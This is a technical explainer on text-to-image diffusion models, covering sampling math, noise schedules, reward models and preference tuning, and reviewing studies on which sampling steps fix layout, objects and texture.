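# Which Sampling Steps Reward Tuning Changes in Image Diffusion Models, and What That Does to Image Content

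## How does a diffusion model make an image, and what does it mean to tune it to a reward?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to ordinary images, a little to some and a lot to others, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, a sampler (the program that runs the network) starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, typically 20 to 50 times, until a clean image remains. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two families of text-to-image models with downloadable weights, both work this way.

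Many developers then train the finished model again to raise the score that an automatic judge gives its images. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) say in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* that this is needed because the original training objective does not by itself produce images that match what users meant or wanted. Several of the tuning methods apply the training signal only to the last few sampling steps. A common view is that the layout of the picture has settled by then and only its finish can still change. If so, this kind of tuning could make images prettier without changing what they show, including content that matters for a safety policy or fairness audit, such as nudity, violence, hateful symbols and who appears in the picture.

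### Mixing an image with noise

Take a clean image $x_0$ and a block of numbers $\epsilon$ of the same size, each an independent draw from a normal distribution, and mix the two:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + s_t\,\epsilon$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0 (the image) to 1 (pure noise). Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, set the endpoints at $a_0=1, s_0=0$ and $a_1=0, s_1=1$. Between them, many older diffusion models follow a curved path on which $a_t^2+s_t^2=1$. Flow-matching models, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, call dominant in image generation, usually take the straight line:

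$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0.3$ the mixture is 70% image and 30% noise. *Flow-GRPO* is a method for tuning such models by reinforcement learning.

The ratio of noise to image grows faster as $t$ increases. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) divides the noise weight by the image weight to get an effective noise scale, $t/(1-t)$. This scale is 1/9 at $t=0.1$, 1 at $t=0.5$, and 9 at $t=0.9$.

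In most current models, $x_0$ is a compressed version of the image rather than a grid of pixels. Esser and colleagues compress the image with an autoencoder, a separate pair of networks that encode and decode it. The encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps 16 numbers per position. The diffusion model works entirely on this compressed version, and the decoder then turns the result into pixels. How well the autoencoder can reconstruct an image therefore limits how fine the detail can be, however good the sampling.

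### The sampling loop

Sampling runs the path backwards. A flow-matching network takes in the current noisy state, the noise level and the prompt $c$, and its output is a velocity $v_\theta$: an estimate of $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction that leads from image to noise. The sampler moves a short way in the opposite direction,

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c),$$

and repeats from the new state. Each such update is one sampling step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 of them per image. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, then showed that the same trained network can skip most of those steps with no retraining, which made sampling 10 to 50 times faster at a minor cost in quality.

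At any point the sampler could also jump straight to the end. With a perfect velocity estimate, subtracting $t$ times the velocity from the noisy state leaves

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon - t(\epsilon - x_0) = x_0 .$$

This is the one-step prediction. (A network that estimates noise instead of velocity gives the same thing as $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - s_t\epsilon_\theta)/a_t$.) The network is trained on squared error, so its best answer is an average over all the clean images that could have led to this noisy state. At $t=1$, as Esser and colleagues note, the optimal prediction is the mean of the data. An early one-step prediction is therefore blurry, and the blur can mean either that an object's position is settled but its detail is missing, or that several positions are still possible and the prediction mixes them. This ambiguity affects anyone who uses such previews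 to find out when a picture's content settles, and any tuning method that scores them.

Ordinary sampling also uses the one-step prediction. Song and colleagues write each step as a sum of three terms: the predicted clean image, scaled down a little; a push back towards the current noise; and, optionally, fresh random noise. Each step therefore predicts the finished image, then covers it with slightly less noise than before.

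### Prompts and guidance

The prompt reaches the image through frozen text encoders, networks that turn words into vectors and do not change during the diffusion model's training. On its own this gives rather weak adherence to the text, and samplers strengthen it with a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. In training, the program blanks out the condition for a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. In sampling, the network runs both ways at each step and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

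$$v_{\text{guided}} = v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

According to *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026), the sampler ignores the prompt when the scale $\gamma$ is 0 and uses the plain conditional estimate when it is 1. Above 1, it can follow the prompt more closely, but with less diversity. The two evaluations still count as one sampling step. Guidance is relevant to claims about tuning because it already trades variety for polish and prompt-following without changing the weights.

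### Deterministic and random samplers

If the fresh-noise term is zero at every step, sampling is deterministic once the initial noise is drawn. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) states that with the deterministic sampler of Song and colleagues, the initial noise uniquely determines the final image. Song and colleagues found that runs with different numbers of steps from the same initial noise produce images with similar high-level features, which does not hold for the random sampler. Flow-matching models sample deterministically by default.

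Reinforcement learning needs randomness, because it works by trying different moves and comparing the results. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the deterministic sampler in *Flow-GRPO* with a random one that gives the same distribution of states at every noise level. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) writes the change compactly:

$$x^{\text{random}}_{t-\Delta} = x^{\text{deterministic}}_{t-\Delta} - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{\epsilon}_\theta + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

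The second term removes a bit more of the estimated noise, and the third puts new noise in its place.

What it means for a step to "fix" part of a picture depends on the sampler. With a deterministic sampler and constant weights and prompt, the starting noise determines the whole picture, including layout and texture, before the first step. The useful question is then how much of the picture can still change if someone changes the prompt, the weights or the state at a given step. With a random sampler, "fix" has a second sense, because each step adds new noise and one can also ask how much of the final picture depends on that noise.

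### One set of weights for every step

A run of 40 steps uses the same network at every step. Ho and colleagues used one set of parameters for all noise levels and gave the network the current level as an extra input, and later models do the same. *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the network needs an input identifying the current time $t$ because its parameters are shared across all times. Stable Diffusion 3 encodes $t$ as a vector, called an embedding, which modulates the network's layers.

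All steps share the same weights, so a gradient computed at the last step also changes the weights that the first step will use in the next run. The effect on the first step's behaviour can vary, because the network takes the noise level as an input and can in principle learn to respond differently to different noise levels.

Some old, indirect evidence suggests that noise levels compete for the network's weights. Song and colleagues point out that if every step had its own parameters, the best solution would not depend on how heavily training weighted each noise level, whereas with shared parameters it can. Ho and colleagues compared two weightings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. When they replaced the weighting suggested by theory with one that put more weight on the harder, noisier cases, the FID (a distance between generated and real images, lower being better) fell from 13.51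 to 3.17. This fits the idea of competition, but the experiment did not isolate sharing as the cause, and it involved training from scratch rather than briefly tuning a trained model.

Tuning often freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The standard method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ for a weight matrix $W$ and replaces $W$ with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, a rank-4 addition has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The same addition is used at every sampling step by default, but because it is separate from the original weights, an experimenter can scale it down or switch it off at chosen steps, which is harder to do after full retraining.

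### Early, late, and how papers count

From here on, "early" means near pure noise and "late" means near the finished image. Papers number the steps differently, so a small $t$ is a late step in some and an early one in others. Ho and colleagues count down from 1,000 at pure noise. Esser and colleagues go from 1 at noise to 0 at the image, as in the formulas above. *OP-GRPO* (2026) and Liu, He and Li's survey of reinforcement learning for these models, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), put noise at 0 and the image at 1. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) uses $t$ first for a continuous noise level and later for a whole-number index of steps.

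A worse trap is to treat equal numbers of steps as equal amounts of noise. Larger images need more noise to hide their content, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so Esser and colleagues move the schedule towards the noisy end with a shift $\alpha$:

$$t' = \frac{\alpha t}{1+(\alpha-1)t}$$

They chose $\alpha = 3.0$ for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, after human raters strongly preferred samples with shifts above 1.5. The formula multiplies the ratio of noise to image by $\alpha$ at every step. FLUX.1 makes a similar adjustment with a parameter $\mu$, which *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) shows to be the logarithm of $\alpha$. According to *TIDE* (2026), $\mu$ in FLUX.1 rises with image size from 0.5 to 1.15 between two anchor points, so $\alpha$ rises from about 1.6 to 3.2.

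For a run whose steps are evenly spaced before the shift, the arithmetic gives:

| Share of steps completed | Noise level, no shift | Noise level, shift 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the shift, the first half of the run covers only a quarter of the noise range, and the last quarter of the run covers half of it. The noise level at which a given step starts also depends on the number of steps. *Flow-GRPO* uses 10 steps per image in training and 40 in normal use. At a shift of 3.0, the last of 10 steps starts from a noise level of 0.25, and the last of 40 starts from about 0.07. Training "only the last step" can therefore cover quite different noise ranges, so it is safer to check which noise levels a method reaches.

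### What the reward measures

A reward model is a network that takes in an image, usually together with its prompt, and returns a single number. Most learn from comparisons: people see two images for one prompt and pick the better. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of alignment, training then adjusts the reward $r$ so that

$$P(\text{image } A \text{ beats image } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

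matches the choices people made. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning.

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to vectors in a common space, and score an image together with its prompt. PickScore comes from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which collected choices from real users of an image-generation site. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that this dataset contains over half a million preferences on 35,000 prompts. HPSv2 was trained on 798,000 choices over 434,000 images, and *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) says each pair contained images generated by two different models from the same prompt. ImageReward also scores an image together with its prompt and was trained on human preferences. *HPSv3* (2025) added real photographs and images from current models to the HPSv2 data.

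Unlike the other rewards, the LAION aesthetic score does not take the prompt as an input. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes it as a few small layers on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder that predict a rating by regression. An image can therefore score highly without matching the prompt, and tuning a generator to this score does not directly reward it for following the prompt.

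None of these reward models is precise. *Human Preference Score* (2023) tested the first version of HPS and found that it agreed with people on the better of two images 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for plain CLIP. Two people agreed with each other 63.5% of the time. The model came close to human agreement, but that agreement is low, which leaves plenty of room for a score to rise without the improvement it is supposed to measure. This failure is called reward hacking.

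GenEval runs an object detector over the image and checks by rule whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions are there, so its score reflects content much more than finish. The category scores are more informative than the total. In the comparison by Esser and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a single requested object 97% of the time but got a requested spatial relation right only 4% of the time. Their own largest model went from 0.68 to 0.71 overall after preference tuning at the same resolution; counting improved from 0.66 to 0.73, while position fell from 0.40 to 0.34. *Flow-GRPO* raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95% by using GenEval-style rules as the reward. The model was therefore trained on the kind of check used to test it, though with different prompts, and Liu and colleagues report that separate measures of image quality stayed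 essentially unchanged. These results show that reward tuning can change which objects appear and where, but not whether tuning the late steps alone can do so.

### Three families of preference tuning

Direct-gradient tuning generates an image, scores it with a reward model, and passes the gradient of the score back through the sampling steps to update the diffusion model's weights. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so many versions pass the gradient back through only the last few steps (truncated backpropagation). Others score a one-step prediction of the finished image instead of the image itself.

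Policy-gradient tuning is a form of reinforcement learning that treats each random sampling step as a move. It generates a batch of images and makes the moves that produced the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can be any numerical score, including one computed from GenEval's rules, because the method doesn't need the reward's gradient.

Preference-pair tuning doesn't need a reward model, and its basic form doesn't need sampling. It takes a pair of images, one of which people preferred, and adds noise to both. It then trains the network so that its denoising improves more on the preferred image than on the other, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. Stable Diffusion 3 went through this kind of tuning.

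### The claim in three parts

The suspicion that training on late steps brings only cosmetic gains rests on the idea that early steps set the structure and late steps refine the details. It combines three claims that each need their own evidence: one about the steps where a method computes gradients, one about the steps where the tuned weights act, and one about the steps where the image comes out different.

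1. **Late steps fix only texture.** When the late steps begin, the composition (which large shapes and objects are present and where they stand) and the semantic content (what a viewer would say the picture shows) can no longer change much. What remains open is texture: fine surface detail, sharpness, grain and local colour. This is a claim about sampling, and researchers can test it on a model that nobody has tuned.

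2. **Training at late steps changes only late steps.** A gradient computed near the finished image alters how the network behaves near the finished image and nowhere else. Common weights make this doubtful from the outset. If it is false, late-step training could move objects and layout even though the late steps themselves cannot.

3. **Reward gains won that way are superficial.** The score goes up because the images look sharper or more polished, while objects, layout and safety-relevant content stay as they were. This would follow if late steps fixed only texture and late-step training stayed put. It could also be true for an unrelated reason, since a reward model that mostly responds to looks would produce superficial gains even if training reached every step.

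## At which sampling steps are layout, objects and texture fixed?

Measurements on untuned models show that large shapes and the positions of objects mostly settle in the first half of the run. Accessories, artistic style and sometimes the identity of an object can still change after that, until the last fifth, when edits change little that a viewer would name. These results support only a weaker version of the claim that late steps fix only texture. The timing also depends on what "fixed" means, because a layout can be detected in the network's internal activity long before it stops being changeable.

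### Switching the prompt during sampling

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) report the broadest measurements in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They start a run with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step they switch to "a realistic photo of an old person", which the sampler uses for the remaining steps. If the finished picture shows an old person, the attribute could still enter at that step. If the picture looks much as it would have without the switch, the new prompt came too late to add the attribute.

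They repeat this for switches at every step, with 100 different starting noises for each pair of prompts. A vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) then looks at each finished picture and answers a yes-or-no question about the added concept. Write $\tau$ for the share of the run that is still to come, so that $\tau=1$ at pure noise and $\tau=0$ at the finished image. The insertion-success curve is

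$$C(\tau)=\frac{\text{pictures that show the concept after a switch at }\tau}{\text{all pictures made with a switch at }\tau}$$

The curve rises with $\tau$, since an earlier switch gives the new prompt more steps to work with. Two crossing points summarise it:

$$\tau_{q}=\min\{\tau : C(\tau)\ge q\},\qquad q=0.5 \text{ or } 0.7$$

$\tau_{50}$ is the last point at which a switch still works at least half the time, so a high value means that the concept is fixed early. With $\tau_{50}=0.46$ and 50 steps, for example, a switch fails more often than it works after step 27. The smaller the gap $\tau_{70}-\tau_{50}$, the more abruptly switches stop working.

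A model may draw the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for instance, often puts mountains into "a realistic photo of a landscape", so a later switch to a prompt with mountains would seem to work even if it had no effect. The researchers discard any starting noise that produces the concept from the original prompt. If too few remain, they also use guidance to push the base image away from the concept.

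The test set has about 800 descriptions, made by placing each concept in eight contexts. The concepts cover people's age, gender and ethnicity; clothing and accessories; animals and other objects; actions; materials; colours; weather, season and time of day; venue; and style. Of the five models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL use a U-Net, an older convolutional design. PixArt-alpha, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are diffusion transformers, which process the image as a sequence of patches. The last two are also rectified-flow models, which use the straight path between image and noise.

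The automatic judge seems good enough for this purpose. Four vision-language models gave closely matching curves for six animal concepts on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Rewording the prompts moved the curves slightly up or down but didn't change their shape or the order of the windows.

### What locks early and what stays open

Style, weather, season, time of day and colour are fixed first, over a narrow range of steps. Age and gender are fixed around the middle of sampling. Ethnicity is fixed later than the other demographic traits in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and accessories are the last of the human properties to be fixed.

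This is roughly the order to expect if coarse patterns emerge from noise before fine ones. A change of season alters light and colour across the whole frame, while a pair of glasses covers only a small patch. But colour comes early here, and accessories and ethnicity come late even though both are semantic content, so the order is not simply "layout, then texture". A fairness audit would look at ethnicity directly.

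Sammani and colleagues give exact crossing times for a few categories. Converted to the share of the run already completed, they are:

| Concept and model | Switch works at least 70% of the time until | Switch works at least 50% of the time until |
|---|---|---|
| Accessories, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% of the run | 54% |
| Accessories, SDXL | 47% | 59% |
| Accessories, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% |
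| Physical traits, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | not stated | 31% |

Even for accessories, switching to a new prompt usually stops working well before the last quarter of the run. These times are averages over many pairings of concept and context, and they exclude pairings that never reach the success level, since those have no crossing time. Individual concepts can also differ from the average. In SDXL, for example, "Asian" can be added much later than other ethnicities.

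Rectified-flow models fix concepts at earlier steps than the older diffusion models, and the window for changing each concept closes more sharply. The noise schedule does not obviously explain this. Stable Diffusion 3.5 usually uses a shift of 3.0, which keeps the image noisy for more of the run and on its own should fix concepts at later steps. If the runs used that shift, the 50% crossing falls at a noise level of about 0.87 for physical traits and about 0.77 for accessories. The models also differ in size, architecture, text encoders and training data, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

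Context can matter as much as category. SDXL can add a cat to a living room fairly late, but a horse has to enter early, seemingly because adding a cat changes less of the half-finished scene. Medical scrubs can be added later in a hospital than on a street, and the reverse is true of a suit. A baby can appear later in a playground than at a bus stop. Female football players and male cashiers also have to enter earlier than the more common pairings of gender and job. There is therefore no single step at which content becomes fixed, and an unusual request may fail at a step where an ordinary one still works.

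Concepts can also change each other's timing. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, a new prompt can insert "female" and "sketch" later in sampling when it adds both than when it adds only one. In most of the other pairs the researchers tried, each concept's timing was much the same as when it was added alone.

### What a prompt switch can and cannot test

The judge looks only for the requested concept, so a switch counts as a success even if the rest of the picture changes completely. The editing experiments in the same study show how large this effect is. Sammani and colleagues made 1,760 edited images by switching prompts at steps with different expected success rates, and measured how similar each edit was to its original with CLIP:

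| Expected success at the chosen step | Similarity to the original image | Match to the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.934 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.224 |
| 70% | 0.835 | 0.234 |
| 90% | 0.768 | 0.245 |

Switching earlier makes the image match the new prompt better but preserves less of the old picture. Some of the early "insertions" must therefore come from redrawing the scene rather than adding one attribute. The researchers recommend the 50% to 70% range for editing. At 50%, a plain prompt switch, which needs no access to the network's internals, beat an established editing method, prompt-to-prompt with null-text inversion, on all three of their measures.

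A failed switch could also mean either that the image has become hard to change, or that the text has lost its influence on an image that something else could still change. There is some evidence for the second explanation. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) estimated how much each component of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium contributes to attributes such as render style and wetness. The share that passes through the text tokens falls as sampling goes on. They suggest that the network relies less on the prompt once the image is clear enough to guide the next step. Reward tuning changes the network's weights and not the prompt, so when switching the prompt at a given step has no effect, tuned weights might still change the image at that step.

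Sammani and colleagues also tested how long a concept could still be removed, by starting with the concept in the prompt and switching to the base prompt partway through. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, removal stopped working considerably earlier than insertion did. This difference would matter for a safety filter that intervenes midway through sampling, but the researchers trust the removal curves less and use insertion as their main measure. A run that starts with the concept prompt has been moving towards the concept since the first step, and the base prompt usually doesn't specify that the concept should be absent. "A photo of a person" also describes a person with glasses, so nothing in the new prompt steers the image away from glasses. Replacing "night" with "morning" is different because the new word contradicts the old one. The deletion score is also hard to interpret, because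 the appendix defines it as the probability of successful removal but then describes low values as success.

Image editing methods had already relied on the same order for years. SDEdit, by Meng and colleagues (2021), adds noise to a rough drawing or a photograph and then denoises it. The layout survives if the added noise is slight, but the model can redraw it if there is more. Prompt-to-prompt, by Hertz and colleagues (2022), changes words in the prompt but keeps the layout by copying attention maps (records of which image regions draw on which word) from the original run into the new one. Balaji and colleagues (2022) saw that the text matters most early in sampling, so they trained separate denoisers for different stages in eDiff-I. Li and colleagues (2025) found that some starting noises give the requested number and arrangement of objects more reliably than others.

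### Reading and moving objects inside the network

Researchers can avoid the text by working on the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with sparse autoencoders in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a larger network's activations as a short list of active concepts, here chosen from 5,120. The team trained separate autoencoders for the first step, the middle and the end of a 50-step run.

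To find out what each concept stood for, they generated 40,000 images, located the objects with automatic detectors, and noted which objects lay where each concept was active. For 5,000 new prompts, they then used the active concepts to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. They scored the predictions by dividing the area where the predicted and actual regions overlap by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

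The score from activations in the network's middle block was already about 0.26 at the first step. That is a loose match, and part of it may come from the prompt alone, since asking for palm trees "in the background" limits where they can be. The score rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off, partly because the automatic outlines used as the correct answer were often less accurate than the late predictions.

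Tinaz and colleagues also edited the activations, because a layout may still be changeable after it becomes readable. To move an object, they strengthened its concepts in one quarter of the image and removed them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a style concept, such as a cartoon look, across the whole image. They split the run into an early stage (the first 40%), a middle stage (the next 40%) and a final stage (the last 20%).

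| Stage of the edit | Object ended in the requested quarter (chance: 25%) | Style edit moved the image towards the target | Visual change caused by the style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

The last column is LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Middle edits changed the style and left the objects where they were. Final edits mostly altered fine texture. The 78% in the last row looks high because any rise in similarity to the target counted as a success. The average rise in that row was less than a third of the average rise in the middle stage.

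This is good evidence that layout is easiest to move early, but weaker evidence that it cannot be moved later. The nominal strength of the object edits was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Each stage had its own autoencoder, so these numbers are not on quite the same scale. Still, the middle-stage edits failed at a tenth of the early nominal strength, and stronger ones might have worked. The U-Net also has shortcuts between its layers that let information bypass the edited block.

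In one failed edit at the middle steps, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left of a picture, where there was a teacup. The book stayed where it was, and the teacup turned into another book. The layout was fixed by then, but the object in one position could still change. This is a serious exception to "only texture remains" if that claim is about semantic content.

The two methods also give different results for style. In prompt-switching experiments, style is among the first things to become fixed, whereas activation edits change it most effectively in the middle steps. These results may not conflict, since the models and measures of success differ. They could also mean that the prompt stops influencing style before style is fixed.

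### Three meanings of "fixed"

Much of the confusion about timing comes from using one word for three findings. A feature of the picture can be readable from the network's activations, visible in the one-step prediction, or no longer changeable by an intervention. Object positions in Stable Diffusion 1.4 show how far apart these are:

| Meaning of "fixed" | When it holds for object positions |
|---|---|
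| A probe can read it from the activations | Roughly, at the first step |
| The one-step prediction shows it | Not yet at the first step |
| An intervention can no longer change it | Mostly by the middle of the run, and not in the early stage |

Tinaz and colleagues' opening example uses the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background". At the first step, the activations already show roughly where the men and the trees will be, although the one-step prediction at that step contains no visible trace of either. Early edits to the same kind of activations still moved an object to another part of the image four times out of five.

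There is no contradiction in this, because an early reading of the activations only predicts the outcome if nobody intervenes. With a deterministic sampler, that prediction could in principle be perfect at the first step, but it still wouldn't show how hard the outcome is to change.

The third meaning is the most relevant to reward tuning, because changing the model's weights is an intervention. The second matters for methods that score one-step predictions, because the reward can depend only on what those predictions show.

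### Diffusion transformers

Tinaz and colleagues expected transformers to behave like the older U-Nets, and work from 2026 largely supports this. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to use the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to answer questions about the final image. They took activations from steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step run, where the noise levels were 0.913, 0.765 and 0.465. The mixture of image and noise was therefore mostly noise for the first three quarters of the steps.

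The most informative questions are about details that the prompt left open, such as the colour of someone's hair. At step 6, the trained reader answered 66.6% of these correctly with the activations and 35.9% without them, when it had to guess. A vision-language model that saw the one-step prediction from the same step answered 43.5% correctly. The activations therefore contained information about the finished picture that the vision-language model could not get from the one-step prediction.

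Answers about layout, the presence of objects, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as good at step 6 as at step 21, while answers about texture, clothing, hair, colour and the exact kind of object improved a lot. Material and colour became more readable mainly between steps 6 and 13, and the number of objects mainly between steps 13 and 21. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that low accuracy at an early step can mean either that the detail is undecided or that the reader fails to find it. These results can therefore show that a detail is available by a given step, but not that it was unavailable earlier.

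The prompt-switching study found that colour locks early, which may be compatible with Yamamoto and colleagues' results because the two studies tested different things. The prompt-switching study tested whether a table, which can fill much of the frame, had the colour named in the new prompt. Yamamoto and colleagues looked at any colour that the prompt left open, including those of hats and hair. Step 13 is also still in the first half of the run, so a colour could become readable between steps 6 and 13 and stop responding to a new prompt soon afterwards.

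How much a one-step prediction reveals depends heavily on the judge. In *Keystone*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) decoded previews from the same model at step 8 of 40, where the noise level is about 0.92 if the shift is 3.0. They showed automatic judges pairs of unfinished images for the same prompt and asked which would pass GenEval when finished. Exactly one image in each pair would pass, so guessing gives 50%.

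| Judge and image | Counting | Position | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific questions, preview at step 8 | 86% | 87% | 62% |
| Specific questions, finished image | 93% | 97% | 68% |
| ImageReward, preview at step 8 | 52% | 57% | 52% |
| ImageReward, finished image | 72% | 66% | 63% |

The first judge is a multimodal model that answers narrow questions, such as whether there are exactly four bananas. It judges counts and positions almost as well from the blurry preview as from the finished image, so most of that information is already visible after a fifth of the steps. Its low score for colours is weak evidence about timing, because it does not do much better on the finished images. ImageReward is close to guessing on the previews, so a reward model could miss a wrong layout even when it is already clearly visible.

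Several smaller findings also suggest that layout forms early. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that after about 20% of the steps, activations already show a coherent layout, though the image still looks noisy. In *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026), attention maps at steps 5 and 10 mark out regions for the requested objects while the decoded states are still mostly noise. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) predicts the quality of the final image from attention maps at step 1, 5, 10 or 15, and the predictions improve with each later step. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) finds that when one concept crowds out another, attention to the missing concept's word fades within the first few steps.

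### The starting noise

Fan and colleagues measured how much the starting noise affects composition when the sampler is deterministic. With one image per prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.68 on GenEval. When they generated eight images per prompt from different starting noises and chose the best with GenEval's own detector, the score rose to 0.90. This selection uses the test's own answers, so it is not a fair way to use the model, but it shows that the untuned model can already produce many of the compositions it usually gets wrong. Choosing with their own judge instead raised the score for spatial relations from 0.26 to 0.58.

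Varying the noise that a random sampler adds at one step tests that step without changing the prompt or the activations. Fan and colleagues did this with the 10-step random sampler from *Flow-GRPO*. They made groups of six images that shared the starting noise and all later noise except at one chosen step. If some images in a group passed GenEval and others failed, the noise at that step had caused the difference.

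This happened in 29 of 40 groups when the chosen step was the first, in 26 when it was the second, and in at most 17 when it was any of steps 3 to 7. The early steps clearly matter most. But with a shift of 3.0, the third step starts from a noise level of about 0.92, and in a fair number of cases it was still undecided at that point whether the picture would show what the prompt asked for.

A pass-or-fail verdict misses any layout change that leaves the verdict the same, and it can flip because of a small change to an object that the detector barely recognises. Steps at which the sampler adds more noise would also tend to produce more differences, so the counts depend on the sampler as well as the model. The counts stop at step 7, where the noise level is still above 0.5, so they leave out the last three steps, the ones the narrowest late-step training would use.

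## Why does coarse structure come before fine detail?

Large shapes emerge first because natural images have most of their power in slow variations across the frame, while noise spreads its power evenly over coarse and fine detail. Noise therefore hides fine detail first, and sampling restores it last. This explains why large features appear before small ones, but not when a picture becomes a horse rather than a truck. A second account, from statistical physics, describes that change as a fork in the sampling path between kinds of image. In both accounts, the order depends on the training data and the kind of noise, and neither implies that everything meaningful is coarse.

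### Image power and noise power

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. A wave's frequency $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image, and its power is its average squared amplitude. A plain wall contributes low frequencies, and hair contributes high ones. In natural images, power falls roughly as $C/f^2$, where the constant $C$ reflects overall contrast. White noise, which has an independent random number at every pixel, has equal power at every frequency, which is set to 1 here.

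Scaling a picture by some factor multiplies its power by the square of that factor. In the mixture $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, the image and the noise are therefore equally strong at frequency $f$ when

$$(1-t)^2\,\frac{C}{f^2}=t^2,\qquad\text{that is, at}\qquad f^*=\sqrt{C}\,\frac{1-t}{t}.$$

Waves slower than $f^*$ stand out above the noise, and faster ones are buried in it. With $\sqrt{C}=16$ cycles per image, chosen for illustration:

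| Noise level $t$ | Highest frequency above the noise | Width of one light or dark band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 cycles per image | 28% of the image |
| 0.5 | 16 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 144 | 0.35% |

Dieleman (2024) derives this relation in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* and credits the first such analysis of diffusion models to Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin's *Generative modelling with inverse heat dissipation*. In the photographs Dieleman analysed, power fell a little faster, with an exponent of 2.454 instead of 2. If $f^*$ is still 16 at $t=0.5$, that exponent gives about 2.7 cycles at $t=0.9$ and 96 at $t=0.1$. Low frequencies still emerge first, but $f^*$ covers a narrower range between these two times.

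The cut-off is gradual. If the size of each wave were an independent Gaussian draw, the best estimate from the noisy state would recover a fraction $1/(1+(f/f^*)^2)$ of its power, which is 90% at a third of $f^*$, 50% at $f^*$ and 10% at three times $f^*$. This partial recovery adds to the blur of early one-step predictions. Dieleman warns that the relation holds only on average over many images, and that counting a wave as visible when its power matches the noise is an arbitrary choice.

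*Flicker-DDPM* (2026) shows the same order in a 500-step run. The slow waves start to change first, while the fast ones stay near their white-noise level until after step 350.

$\sqrt{C}$ also depends on resolution. If the same picture has twice as many pixels per side, each slow wave covers four times as many independent noise values, which partly average out. The wave's power relative to the noise is then four times higher, so $\sqrt{C}$ doubles. The schedule shift that Esser and colleagues use cancels this doubling, because a shift of 2 cuts $f^*$ in half at every step.

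### What changes in a compressed latent space

Stable Diffusion 3 encodes an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as a latent grid of 128 by 128 positions, which can hold waves of at most 64 cycles across each side. If the latent also had $\sqrt{C}=16$, its 64-cycle waves would rise above the noise at $t=0.2$.

Pixel detail finer than that has no frequency of its own in the latent. The encoder stores it in the 16 numbers at each position, along with the colour and shape of the patch, and the decoder reconstructs it at the end. The point at which this detail emerges therefore depends on how strongly the encoder represents it in those numbers, and the $1/f^2$ rule for pixels doesn't predict it.

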